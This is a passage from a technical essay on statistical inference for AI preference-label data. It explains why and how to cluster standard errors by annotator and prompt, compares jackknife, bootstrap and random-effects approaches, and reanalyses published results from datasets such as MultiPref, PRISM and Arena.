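Preference data usually fall under the first case, since the annotators and the prompts are both samples from larger populations. If the panel of annotators is the whole population and the form shuffles which response appears on which side, clustering by prompt is enough. If the same panel takes part in the experiment with instructions, the prompts are sampled and treatment assignment is clustered by annotator, so the analyst needs to cluster by both prompt and annotator.

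Yap's simulations show that confidence intervals can be too narrow with too little clustering and too wide with too much. When the study sampled a quarter of the clusters of each kind, 95% intervals contained the true effect 33% of the time without clustering, 88% with one-way clustering and 97% with two-way clustering. In another simulation, the study sampled a tenth of the clusters of one kind and all those of the other, with random assignment. The intervals then contained the true effect 96% of the time with one-way clustering on the sampled kind and 99.9% with two-way clustering, which gave a variance about 2.6 times as large.

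In this framework, the usual one-way variance can't be too small when samples are large, but the two-way variance can. Yap had to construct an artificial population to make the two-way variance too small, and coverage was still 94.0%. This can't happen if the treatment's effects on observations that share a cluster are positively correlated on the whole, which Xu and Yap consider reasonable in most applications. The crossed bootstrap, which resamples annotators and prompts independently, can overstate the variance for a separate reason, even when the annotators and prompts are both genuine samples.

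### A reward model serves people outside the panel

Abadie and colleagues mention a case that resembles preference labelling. They say researchers shouldn't cluster by judge if a court assigns defendants to judges at random. Many labelling projects distribute response pairs to annotators more or less at random, so one could argue against clustering by annotator too.

A study of a court can reasonably cover only that court's judges, because they decide its cases, but a reward model trained on 227 people's labels is used to train a language model for users who never labelled anything. The 227 annotators are a tiny fraction of the population the result is meant for, which is one of the conditions under which the usual clustered standard error is approximately right. The design-based argument therefore supports clustering by annotator for most training signals.

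Sometimes the annotators are the whole population of interest. For example, a developer may ask the specialists who wrote its safety policy to judge whether responses comply with it. If their opinion defines compliance, they are the population. A company auditing whether its own annotators followed their instructions is also interested only in those annotators.

A harder objection is that annotators aren't a random sample of a language model's users. Vendors recruit them, often for particular skills. The clustered standard error then measures how much the result would vary if the vendor had recruited other people, and it leaves out any systematic difference between those people and the users. The fixed-panel standard error leaves out even more, so this objection doesn't justify using it. We would treat the clustered standard error as a lower limit on the uncertainty about users.

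The choice of population can determine whether a preference is distinguishable from an even split. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students judged the same 60 pairs of short stories. Twenty pairs compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting, and GPT-5 won 62.9% of the 140 overall votes. If the votes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 55% to 71%. The study's interval, from a model that lets both readers and story pairs vary at random, runs from 45.7% to 80.8%, which includes an even split. Across all 60 pairs, one student chose the reasoning model 36.7% of the time and another 80%.

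Those differences would add no uncertainty if the study only described which stories these seven students preferred, but it is about readers, so the wider interval is the relevant one. Even that interval may be too narrow for readers in general, because the researchers picked the seven from 70 applicants in the English and psychology departments of one university.

### Six models

Analysts usually give each model that writes responses its own coefficient, called a fixed effect, rather than treating the models as a random draw from a population. Zilinskas and colleagues did this for Compar:IA. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, also uses fixed strengths and clusters its standard errors by pair, not by model.

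There are good reasons not to cluster by model when there are only six models, as in MultiPref or MT-Bench. People often want to know about those particular models, for example to choose which one's responses to train on. The researchers also chose the models deliberately, so there was no random draw to repeat. And six models reveal little about how much models vary in general. If true strengths follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the spread among all models runs from 0.6 to 2.5 times the spread among the six, even if we know each strength exactly. The large-sample theory for two-way clustering also requires many clusters of each kind, so we can't rely on it with six.

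Fixed effects also make the result specific to the models in the data. A Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every model's score would not change its predictions. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore centre the coefficients on zero, which makes each rating relative to the average of the models compared. Replacing two weak models with strong ones would lower the ratings of the other four, even if those four gave the same responses.

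The story study fits each of its three match-ups separately, so its conclusions are similarly narrow. GPT-5 did somewhat better than GPT-4o at both reasoning settings, but DeepSeek-R1 won only 42.9% of votes against DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the extra reasoning training. Pooling the match-ups gives the reasoning models 55.2% of the votes. More readers or stories would make that average more precise for these models, but three match-ups from two companies can't show whether reasoning training helps storytelling in general.

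In the Compar:IA example, fixed effects don't account for length helping some models more than others, and such differences can matter a lot. In one simulation by Abadie and colleagues, every cluster had its own intercept, but the treatment's effect and frequency both varied widely between clusters. The unclustered 95% intervals contained the true average effect only 28% of the time, even though the sample included every cluster.

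With six models, an analyst can estimate a separate weight on length for each one and report the average. Two-way clustering by annotator and prompt then gives a standard error for that average that accounts for the uncertainty from drawing new annotators and new prompts, but not from adding a seventh model.

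## What if there are few annotators or unequal workloads?

A clustered standard error is an estimate, and it can be inaccurate even with tens of thousands of labels if few annotators produced them. The estimate of annotator variance uses one squared sum of residuals per annotator, so forty annotators give forty squared sums, whether each labelled ten response pairs or a thousand. With more labels from the same people, we can measure their tastes more precisely, but we learn little about how much tastes vary among other people.

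In Tabord-Meehan's simulations of dyadic data with 50 units, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.1% of the time with 1,225 observations and 90.2% of the time with only 86. Having 14 times as much data made little difference, whereas raising the number of units to 250 brought both figures to about 94%.

If $G$ annotators have equal workloads and roughly normal tastes, the estimated annotator variance has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(G-1)}$. To allow for this error, analysts replace 1.96 with a larger critical value from the t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. With two-way clustering, $G$ is usually the number of annotators or the number of prompts, whichever is smaller.

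| Annotators | Typical error of the variance estimate | Critical value for a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 4.30 |
| 7 | 58% | 2.45 |
| 12 | 43% | 2.20 |
| 40 | 23% | 2.02 |
| 227 | 9% | 1.97 |

For Dana, Eli and Fay in the three-by-four example, the annotator standard error with its small-sample factor is 0.289. Multiplying by 4.30 gives an interval of 50% plus or minus 124 percentage points, which covers every possible win rate. The naive interval runs from 22% to 78%.

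The same problem arises in benchmarks, where the data points are questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars based on the normal approximation are usually far too small with fewer than a few hundred data points. The software in Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. These thresholds were not designed for annotators, but they are a reason for caution in studies with seven or twelve annotators.

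### Unequal workloads

If a few people give most of the labels, the data contain less information about annotators than the headcount suggests. When annotator $a$ gives $n_a$ of the $n$ labels, the effective number of annotators is

$$G_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_a n_a^2}.$$

This equals the headcount when workloads are equal. Suppose there are 40 annotators, ten of whom give 70% of the labels in equal parts, while the other thirty share the rest equally. Each busy annotator gives 7% of the labels and each of the others gives 1%, so

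$$G_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{10 \times 0.07^2 + 30 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{1}{0.052} \approx 19.$$

Because of differences in taste, the standard error of a mean now can't fall below $\tau/\sqrt{19}$, which is 44% higher than the earlier floor of $\tau/\sqrt{40}$. Some datasets may have much more even workloads than this. In Community Alignment, the mean number of labels per annotator is 65 and the median is 67, which suggests that a few very busy people don't supply most of the labels.

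Unequal workloads also make the variance estimate less reliable. In our example, the ten busy annotators account for 94% of the sum of squared workloads, so the estimate depends almost entirely on them. If differences in taste cause nearly all the uncertainty, we calculate that the estimate has about 10.5 degrees of freedom, which gives a critical value of 2.21.

The variance estimate is also too low on average, because annotators with many labels pull the overall mean towards their own labels, which shrinks their residuals. With forty equal workloads, the estimate is 2.5% too low, and the usual factor of 40/39 corrects it. With the unequal workloads, it is 8% too low, and the same factor corrects less than a third of the shortfall. Allowing for both problems, the interval should be about 18% wider than one using 1.96 and the uncorrected standard error.

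In one of Tabord-Meehan's designs, two units appeared in very many pairs and the rest in only a few. With 100 units, 95% intervals contained the true value 86.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% when every unit was paired with every other. Even with 800 units, coverage stayed below 92%. Tabord-Meehan proposes using the t distribution with

$$\kappa = G \times \frac{\text{median number of observations per unit}}{\text{largest number of observations per unit}}$$

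degrees of freedom. This raised coverage in the unequal design from 86.1% to 93.6%. In our example, $\kappa$ is $40 \times 1/7$, or 5.7, and the critical value is about 2.48. This is more cautious than our 2.21, and Tabord-Meehan describes the rule as ad hoc.

Tabord-Meehan expects this correction, combined with other small-sample corrections, to work for most datasets with at least 150 units. MultiPref's 227 annotators meet that guideline, but HH-RLHF's 115 annotators and MT-Bench's 80 prompts don't. The guideline comes from dyadic data, so it applies only roughly to annotators and prompts.

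Unequal workloads aren't a problem in principle if there are enough annotators. Earlier theory for two-way clustering required annotators to be interchangeable, meaning that swapping their names would not change the distribution of the data. Yap's *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) proves that the method can work in large samples without this assumption.

An analyst can also recover the lost precision by averaging the annotators' win rates, which gives all forty people equal weight. If differences in taste cause most of the uncertainty, this lowers the standard error by 31%. But it estimates the preference of the average annotator, while a reward model trained on every label learns mostly from the busy ones. If busy annotators have different tastes from the rest, the more precise estimate won't match the preferences in the training data.

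### Negative variances and the jackknife

The two-way variance estimate can be negative, as we saw earlier. With several coefficients, the estimate is a matrix, and it can give a negative variance for a combination of coefficients even when each coefficient's own variance is positive. For example, the estimated variances of the weights on length and bold text could both be positive while the estimated variance of their difference is negative.

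A common repair replaces the negative eigenvalues of the estimated covariance matrix with zero, but this implies complete certainty about the corresponding combinations of weights. Tabord-Meehan used a tiny positive number instead, which still implies near-certainty. In Tabord-Meehan's simulations, the repair was never needed at sample sizes where the intervals had adequate coverage, so a negative variance is a sign that the data have too few units.

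Harrison and Jacho-Chávez (2026), in *Rate-Agnostic Wald Inference for Dyadic Regressions*, study a jackknife that can't give a negative variance. It deletes one unit with all its observations, refits the regression, and repeats this for every unit. With $M$ units, the variance estimate is $(M-1)/M$ times the sum of the squared deviations of the refitted estimates from their mean. For preference labels, the units are the annotators and the prompts, so the three-by-four example has seven units. Its jackknife standard error is 0.343, compared with 0.204 for two-way clustering.

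The jackknife variance estimate tends to be too large because each label belongs to two units, so its square is counted twice. With many annotators and prompts, the estimate is roughly the sum of the annotator and prompt variances, without subtracting $V_{\text{both}}$. In simulations by Harrison and Jacho-Chávez with 40 units, the ordinary dyadic standard errors were 13–19% too small, while the jackknife standard errors were 9–39% too large. With 160 units, the ordinary ones were 2–5% too small and the jackknife ones were 2–31% too large.

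In their main theoretical result, Harrison and Jacho-Chávez prove that the Wald test, the standard joint test of several coefficients, remains valid in large samples even if the estimates become more precise at different rates as the data grow. The analyst doesn't need to know the rates, but the result requires a condition on how dependence accumulates. Earlier theory assumed equal rates, which may not hold in preference data. The estimated contrast between experts and crowdworkers becomes more precise mainly with more annotators, but the estimated tendency to choose the left response can become more precise with more labels if the form shuffles the sides and annotators share the same tendency.

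In their simulations with different rates and 160 units, a test that should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time did so 6.3–7.0% of the time. With 40 units, it did so 12.5–14.4% of the time, so the theory doesn't solve the problem of having few annotators. The jackknife version rejected the true hypothesis 4.5–5.3% of the time across these designs. The proofs cover linear regression with a fixed number of coefficients, but not yet Bradley-Terry regression or regressions with a separate coefficient for every annotator.

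Harrison and Jacho-Chávez also analysed 9,613 trade flows among 136 countries. One hypothesis was that the exporter's GDP and the importer's GDP have equal coefficients. The ordinary test statistic was 21.0, above the critical value of 3.84, but it fell to 3.80 with dyadic clustering and 2.96 with the jackknife. The dyadic variance matrix was not positive definite in any of twelve random subsamples of 40 countries each.

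### Wild bootstraps and permutation tests

A wild bootstrap tests a hypothesis by randomly changing the signs of residuals. To test whether the weight on length is zero, an analyst fits the model with that weight set to zero and calculates each label's contribution. The analyst then flips a coin for each annotator to decide whether to reverse the signs of all that person's contributions, recalculates the estimate and its standard error, and divides the estimate by the standard error. This is repeated thousands of times with new coin flips. If few of the resulting ratios are as large as the ratio from the original data, the data are evidence against a weight of zero.

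MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2021) developed wild bootstraps for two-way clustering. Reversing the signs of residuals by annotator preserves dependence within annotators but not within prompts, so it is important to compute each bootstrap round's t-statistic with that round's own two-way standard error.

The method still needs at least six annotators to reach significance at the 5% level, however many labels they give. Three annotators have only eight combinations of signs, and reversing every sign gives a ratio of the same size, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 25%. It is 6.25% with five annotators and 3.1% with six.

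*Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) gives permutation tests that don't need many clusters to be valid. They rely on the assumption that suitable rearrangements of the clusters leave the distribution of the errors unchanged. The paper's model is for a full grid, with an observation for every combination of clusters. MultiPref is far from a full grid, so an analyst would have to adapt the method.

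### When annotator and prompt effects cancel

The usual intervals can also fail when there are many annotators, if neither annotators nor prompts have an effect on average but particular combinations of them do. Suppose half the annotators want long answers to coding prompts and short answers to everything else, while the other half want the reverse. If half the prompts concern coding, every annotator chooses the longer response half the time, and the longer response wins half the time on every prompt. But the annotator's type and the prompt's subject together determine every label.

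Now suppose 100 annotators each label the same 100 prompts. If 55 annotators are of the first type and 55 prompts concern coding, the longer response wins $55 \times 55 + 45 \times 45 = 5{,}050$ of the 10,000 comparisons, or 50.5%. The error comes from multiplying the annotator imbalance by the prompt imbalance. It is typically about half a percentage point, the same as for 10,000 independent labels, so the naive standard error is the right size. But the product of two normal variables isn't normal. It is more than three standard errors from zero about 2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a normal variable.

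Two-way clustering does badly here. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two imbalances, measured in standard deviations, the two-way variance divided by the naive variance is approximately

$$X^2 + Y^2 - 1.$$

This is negative in about 39% of samples, and adding more annotators and prompts doesn't make that less common. The negative variance in the earlier two-by-two example was a small case of the same problem.

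This could happen if a labelling form shuffles the two sides once for each response pair and shows every annotator the same order. Some annotators lean towards the left and others towards the right, and a regression on length multiplies each person's habit by whether the longer response is on the left. Shuffling the sides separately for every label avoids this. In Tabord-Meehan's simulation of a similar cancellation, 95% intervals contained the true value only 84.0% of the time with 250 units.

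Menzel proposed a bootstrap for multiway data in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (2017). *Algorithmic Subsampling under Multiway Clustering* (Chiang, Li and Sasaki, 2021) draws on Menzel's analysis of cases where the estimate is not approximately normal, but proposes discarding labels at random instead. Two labels that share an annotator or prompt are then rarely both kept, and the estimate becomes approximately normal again.

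This loses a lot of precision because the number of labels kept must be close to the number of annotators or prompts, whichever is smaller. In our example, keeping 1% of the 10,000 labels would raise the standard error from 0.5 to 5 percentage points. MultiPref already resembles a grid with most of its labels removed, since it contains under 2% of the possible combinations of annotators and response pairs. If the pairs were assigned at random, the product of the two imbalances would account for only about 2% of the variance from such combinations. The problem matters more for full grids, such as the story study in which seven readers judged the same 60 pairs.

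### The crossed bootstrap

The crossed bootstrap, which Owen calls the pigeonhole bootstrap, resamples annotators with replacement, separately resamples prompts with replacement, and recalculates the estimate. If it draws an annotator twice and a prompt three times, that annotator's label on that prompt counts six times. It requires no variance formula, so an analyst can use it for a reward model's accuracy or a language model's rank as easily as for a win rate. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that it is valid in large samples for a broad class of estimators.

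We can work out its variance by treating the number of times each annotator or prompt is drawn as an independent random weight with mean 1 and variance 1. The average square of such a weight is 2. A label's weight is its annotator's weight times its prompt's weight, so the covariance between two labels' weights depends on what they share:

- For a label with itself, it is $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$.
- For two labels that share only an annotator or only a prompt, it is $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$.
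- For two labels that share neither, it is $1 \times 1 - 1 = 0$.

The bootstrap therefore counts each product of residuals between labels that share a member once, as two-way clustering does, but counts each squared residual three times instead of once. If every annotator labels a prompt at most once,

$$V_{\text{bootstrap}} = V_{\text{annotator}} + V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{naive}} = V_{\text{two-way}} + 2V_{\text{naive}}.$$

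In the three-by-four example, the total is $8 + 1 + 3 = 12$ instead of 6, and the standard error is 0.289 instead of 0.204. (If we actually draw three names and four prompts, we get 0.259, because the counts must add up to three and four and so aren't quite independent. This difference disappears with many annotators and prompts.) If all the labels are independent, each of the three variances is about equal to the naive one, so the standard error is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73.

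The excess is always two naive variances, so it matters less when the labels are more dependent. For many annotators and prompts, the table shows how much larger the jackknife and bootstrap standard errors are than the two-way one. The MultiPref rows use the earlier assumptions about variance shares.

| Case | Two-way design effect | Jackknife ÷ two-way | Crossed bootstrap ÷ two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
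| Experts versus crowdworkers, no individual differences | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.87 |
| Independent labels | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| MultiPref, annotator share 0.01 | 3.43 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| MultiPref, annotator share 0.05 | 10.77 | 1.05 | 1.09 |

A signal that looks uncertain under the crossed bootstrap may therefore be reliable, particularly if its annotator effects are small. A signal that remains clear has passed a demanding test, provided there are enough annotators. With only three, one resample in nine contains the same person three times, and resampling can't show how anyone outside those three would label the data.

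Other weights can reduce the excess but can't remove it. Owen and Eckles study weights with other variances in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011). If each weight has variance $t$ and we divide the resulting bootstrap variance by $t$, we get

$$V_{\text{annotator}} + V_{\text{prompt}} + t\,V_{\text{naive}}.$$

Matching the two-way variance would require $t = -1$, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative. This fits a more general result. According to *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), McCullagh showed in 2000 that no resampling method gives the correct variance for crossed random effects. An analyst can still get the two-way variance by subtracting two naive variances from the crossed bootstrap's variance, but the result can again be negative.

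### Resampling raters within items

A common alternative resamples prompts and then, separately for each prompt, resamples the people who labelled it. This treats one person's labels on different prompts as if they came from different people.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, compared the two methods using DICES-350, a dataset in which all 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. They simulated one AI model that matched the human ratings and another with 30% of its responses altered at random, then tested whether they could detect the difference. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when they tracked raters across conversations and 0.019 when they didn't. With 20% altered, the difference in accuracy was significant at 25,000 ratings without tracking,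 but still not significant at 50,000 with tracking.

In another dataset, the same people rated all 20 social media comments in a batch. With 30% of responses altered, finding a significant difference in accuracy took at least 500 ratings without tracking and 2,500 when the resampling kept the batches intact.

These comparisons probably overstate the effect of lasting differences between raters. Even when ratings are independent, the crossed bootstrap gives a larger variance for a mean than resampling raters within conversations does, because it adds more of the noise from individual ratings. Some of the increase in the p-values could therefore come from the crossed bootstrap itself. Repeating the comparison after shuffling the raters' names within each conversation would help, because shuffling would remove any lasting differences between raters.

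### Random-effects models

Another approach is to model the differences between annotators and prompts directly. For the weight on length, a crossed random-effects model could be

$$P(\text{annotator } a \text{ chooses the first response}) = \sigma\big((\beta + u_a + v_p)\,x_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the difference in length, $u_a$ is how far the annotator's weight on length is from the average, and $v_p$ is the corresponding difference for the prompt. The usual model assumes that the $u_a$ and $v_p$ are independent draws from two normal distributions and estimates the spread of each. Two-way clustering assumes much less, because it leaves the form of the dependence open.

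A random-effects model can make better use of unequal workloads because, when annotators differ greatly, it gives less weight to extra labels from the busiest people. In the example with 40 annotators, it would approach the equal weighting that lowers the standard error by 31%. Its variance estimates also can't be negative. In the three-by-four example, a random-effects analysis of the win rate estimates the prompt variance as zero and gives a standard error of 0.289. This matches the result of clustering by annotator with the small-sample factor, and avoids the artefact that made the two-way standard error too small. But the model still estimates the annotator variance from three people, so it still needs a critical value of 4.30.

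These gains depend on including the right kinds of differences. As with the emoji ratings, a separate baseline for each annotator doesn't account for differences in how annotators respond to a feature. Maurer and colleagues also used only baselines, so they may understate the uncertainty of their finding that hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. They acknowledge that one can argue for including such differences, but say they lacked the computing resources. Their seven models took a total of about 58 days to run, though each had hundreds of effects. A model with one varying weight on length should be much faster, and a two-way standard error requires only one ordinary regression.

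Owen notes that normal random-effects models are hard to fit when the data are severely unbalanced. Another difficulty arises if the annotators who label the most have unusual tastes, because the model's estimate is then closer to the average preference over annotators than to the average over labels.

Even with equal workloads, $\beta$ differs from the weight that an ordinary Bradley-Terry regression estimates. In the earlier example, annotators choose the longer response either 80% or 40% of the time. Averaging their personal weights gives a log-odds of 0.49, or a win rate of 62%, but the pooled win rate is 60%, or a log-odds of 0.41. A standard reward model learns the pooled weight, so we would use clustered standard errors to judge its precision and a random-effects model to study how annotators differ.

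## Does the correction change which signals look reliable?

A signal counts as significant at the 5% level if its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Let $z$ be the estimate divided by its naive standard error, and suppose the correct standard error is $r$ times as large. With the correct standard error the estimate is only $z/r$ standard errors from zero, so the signal loses its significance only if

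$$1.96 < |z| < 1.96\,r.$$

The correction does not change whether a signal outside this range is significant. When $r$ is less than 1, which can happen when experts and crowdworkers label the same response pairs, signals between $1.96\,r$ and 1.96 become significant.

Earlier we calculated $r$ for four datasets, assuming that annotators account for 1% of the variance in labels and ignoring response pairs. The table turns those ratios into ranges. Its last column shows how often a signal that is really zero would look significant with the naive standard error, which should happen 5% of the time.

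| Dataset | $r$ | Naive $z$ that loses significance | False alarms with the naive standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 1.09 | 1.96 to 2.14 | 7% |
| Community Alignment | 1.28 | 1.96 to 2.51 | 13% |
| MultiPref | 1.68 | 1.96 to 3.29 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.96 | 1.96 to 7.76 | 62% |

In a large dataset, these ranges cover only very weak preferences. With all of MultiPref's labels, the correction would change the conclusion about whether people prefer longer responses only if the longer response won between 50.5% and 50.8% of the time. For HH-RLHF, the range is 50.2% to 50.9%. The range is wider for a difference between groups, because each group supplies only part of the labels. The correction would change the conclusion about a difference between MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers if that difference were between about 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points.

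The false alarms matter more when a team tests many features at once. If it tests 40 response features on MultiPref and none of them affects people's choices, it should expect two false findings at the 5% level, but with naive standard errors it would get about ten. A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.23, and the team would still expect about two false findings, even though the correction is supposed to keep the chance of any below 5%.

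To see how often real signals fall in the range, we would ideally have naive, one-way and two-way standard errors for the same signal. The results below include only one or two of these, so we calculated some of the others from published figures.

### Arena votes, clustered by prompt

Lee computed standard errors for the win rate, with and without clustering by prompt, for 34 pairs of models in Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each. The median ratio was 1.000 and the 99th percentile was below 1.001. Ratios like these could not change any verdict, and we'd expect them when almost every vote on a given pair of models has its own prompt.

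Lee didn't cluster by voter, and doing so would need to have a much larger effect to overturn most of these comparisons. In the median pair, one model wins 82% of the decisive votes. Even with only 200 votes, that is about 12 naive standard errors from an even split, so the correct standard error would have to be six times the naive one to make the lead insignificant. The closest tenth of the pairs could lose significance more easily. A model that wins 58.2% of 200 votes is 2.4 naive standard errors ahead, and its lead would become insignificant if the correct standard error were 1.2 times the naive one.

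We doubt that voters push the ratio that high for a single pair of models. The site chooses which models a voter sees, and 20 models would make 190 pairings, so somebody who votes 100 times would cast about one vote for every two pairings. But all 100 votes would count towards a signal that pools the pairings, such as the weight on length.

Lee's result doesn't show that labels on the same prompt are independent. Lee also reports that win rates vary about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Arena as in MT-Bench, and attributes this to MT-Bench's curated questions. But when a prompt has only one vote, its win rate is either 0% or 100%, so differences between voters can't be separated from differences between prompts. This is why Lee's estimate of the variance within Arena prompts is 0.000. MT-Bench averages several votes per question, which by itself would make win rates vary less between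 its prompts.

Prompts repeat in MT-Bench, where each of the 15 pairings of models has roughly 220 votes on 80 questions. If response pairs account for 20% of the variance, clustering by prompt would multiply the standard error by about 1.17, so only results with a naive $z$ between 1.96 and about 2.3 would lose significance. Lee finds three pairings within 10 points of an even split, with a median margin of 3.7 points, or about 1.1 naive standard errors. The other twelve have margins of more than 10 points, or at least 2.6 naive standard errors even if a quarter of the votes were ties. Clustering by prompt would probably not change which of the 15 pairings show a significant difference, though clustering by annotator might.

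Lee's sensitivity analysis shows how much more sensitive small margins are to correlation between votes. Lee calculates how many votes a study needs for a 90% chance of detecting a difference if every vote is correlated with every other. For the median Arena margin, the study needs 26 votes without correlation and 34 with a correlation of 0.01. For a model that wins 55% of the time, it needs 1,051 votes without correlation and 1,174 with a correlation of 0.0001, and no number of votes is enough with a correlation of 0.001. Treating all votes as one cluster is an extreme assumption for separate visitors to a website, but it is more realistic for a vendor whose annotators all receive the same training.

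### PRISM ratings, clustered by participant

Chen and colleagues clustered by participant throughout, so their conclusions about which signals are reliable already include the correction. Two-way clustering by participant and prompt would give the same standard errors, because prompts in PRISM are nested within participants. The weights are in rating points per standard deviation of the feature.

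| Feature | Weight | Clustered standard error | Weight ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | 0.19 | 19.4 |
| Length | 5.56 | 0.31 | 17.9 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | 0.20 | −10.7 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | 0.19 | 10.2 |
| Coherence | 1.58 | 0.22 | 7.2 |
| Caution markers | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.3 |

There is no sign here that people reward or punish caution markers, which are phrases that warn or add a caveat. A naive analysis would almost certainly have led to the same conclusion. For the weight on caution markers to look significant, its naive standard error would have to be below 0.026, less than a sixth of the clustered one. Each participant rated only about 21 of these responses, so if a tenth or less of the variance came from participants' lasting tastes, $r$, the ratio of the clustered standard error to the naive one, would be at most about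 1.7. The other five weights are so far from zero that they would look significant with any plausible naive standard error.

One PRISM result allows a direct comparison of the naive and clustered standard errors. Chen and colleagues used weights estimated from opening turns to predict later choices between two answers from the same model, much as a developer would test a reward model's accuracy. The predictions matched the answer that the participant rated higher in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, with a standard error of 0.4 points from resampling participants. The naive standard error would be 0.37 points. Because Chen and colleagues rounded theirs to one decimal place, the ratio of clustered to naive could be anywhere from 0.94 to 1.21. The accuracy is about 12 standard errors above chance either way.

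The ratio is small partly because each participant supplied only about 13 of these pairs. At that workload, a ratio of 1.21 corresponds to an annotator share of about 0.04, which would give a ratio of about 2.9 with MultiPref's workloads. A ratio of 1.00 would correspond to a share of zero. This comparison therefore limits how much dependence there could be in PRISM, but we can learn little from it about larger workloads.

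Contrasts between people come closer to the significance threshold. Chen and colleagues tested whether participants who said an attribute such as factuality mattered to them also gave more weight to a text feature meant to capture it. Averaged over seven attributes, the effect was 0.09 rating points with a standard error of 0.08. Without the tenth of participants who differed most in how they scored answers from the same model, the effect was 0.14 (p = 0.10). If clustering raised the standard error by 20% or more, which is plausible for a contrast between people, a naive standard error would have made this second estimate significant.

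Other contrasts between participants remain significant after clustering. Participants who had earlier asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length, a difference 3.3 clustered standard errors from zero. Those who ranked helpfulness above other attributes gave more weight to relevance, with a p-value of 0.02 after clustering, but the p-value rose to 0.15 when Chen and colleagues allowed for having tested seven attributes.

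The same is true of their attempts to predict people's choices from personal information. Using a participant's written comments from other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.24 after resampling participants. That gain is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, but it was one of twelve comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction would require about 2.9. A more flexible model without any personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.52, and would easily meet that threshold. These intervals hold the trained models fixed, so they leave out the variation from training on other people's ratings.

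### MultiPref, with annotators and prompts resampled

MultiPref's annotators compared two responses overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, used the comparisons on these three criteria to test whether one person's view of the criteria can replace another's. They applied a fixed rule that picks a response only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Then they counted how often the rule's pick was the opposite of the annotator's overall choice.

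When the rule used the annotator's own judgements of the criteria, it picked the wrong response for 16 of 2,707 labels, or 0.6%. When it used the average judgement of the other three annotators on the same response pair, it was wrong for 780, or 28.8%. The increase is 28.2 points, with a 95% interval from 24.8 to 31.7. Pan and colleagues computed the interval with a crossed bootstrap that resampled annotators and prompts 20,000 times and kept the two results for each label together.

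In a second experiment, they tried to settle cases in which an annotator's criteria conflict, for example because one response is more helpful and the other more truthful. They used up to four of the annotator's earlier conflicts to find which weightings of the criteria were consistent with that person's choices, and let the rule decide whenever all of those weightings favoured the same response. This added 110 decisions among 4,847 labels, or 2.27 percentage points, with an interval from 0.99 to 3.82.

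Pan and colleagues don't give naive standard errors for these two effects, but we can calculate them from the counts. For the first effect, 772 labels changed from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. The crossed bootstrap overstates the variance by about two naive variances, so we subtracted that amount.

| | Others' criteria instead of own | Decisions added by inferred weightings |
|---|---|---|
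| Estimate, in points | 28.2 | 2.27 |
| Naive standard error | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Standard error implied by the bootstrap interval | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| After removing the bootstrap's excess | 1.26 | 0.65 |
| Ratio to the naive standard error | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Estimate ÷ corrected standard error | 22 | 3.5 |

Both effects remain significant with any of these standard errors. The first would still be significant if the correct standard error were 16 times the naive one, and the second if it were five times the naive one.

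The two ratios differ a lot even though the same 80 annotators supplied both sets of labels. If annotators cause all the dependence and have equal workloads, the annotator share is about 0.03 for the first effect and 0.14 for the second. The larger share makes sense because the inferred weightings are specific to each annotator. The rule can decide many more of a person's labels when their earlier choices narrow down the weightings, and it decides none for the 14 people whose choices revealed nothing about the weightings. An analyst who measured $r$ for the first effect and reused it for the second would get a standard error less than half as large as it should be.

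The first interval may be slightly too narrow because the crossed bootstrap misses some of the dependence between labels. It resamples the annotators whose choices the rule predicts, but each of them is also among the "others" used to predict someone else's choice. If Gus judges truthfulness carelessly, he can cause errors in predicting Hana's choice on one prompt and Ivan's on another. Those two labels share neither a prompt nor the annotator being predicted, so the bootstrap treats them as independent. This resembles the dyadic problem, but it could hardly matter for an effect 22 standard errors from zero.

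The correction could matter for a third comparison, which lies near the threshold. Pan and colleagues tested whether averaging three people's judgements caused the errors by using one randomly chosen person's judgements instead. On 2,175 labels, one person's judgements gave 651 errors and the average of three gave 590, so averaging reduced the error rate by 2.8 points. The interval, which they widened to allow for three comparisons, ran from a reduction of 5.59 points to an increase of 0.18. They concluded that the data don't establish an effect of averaging.

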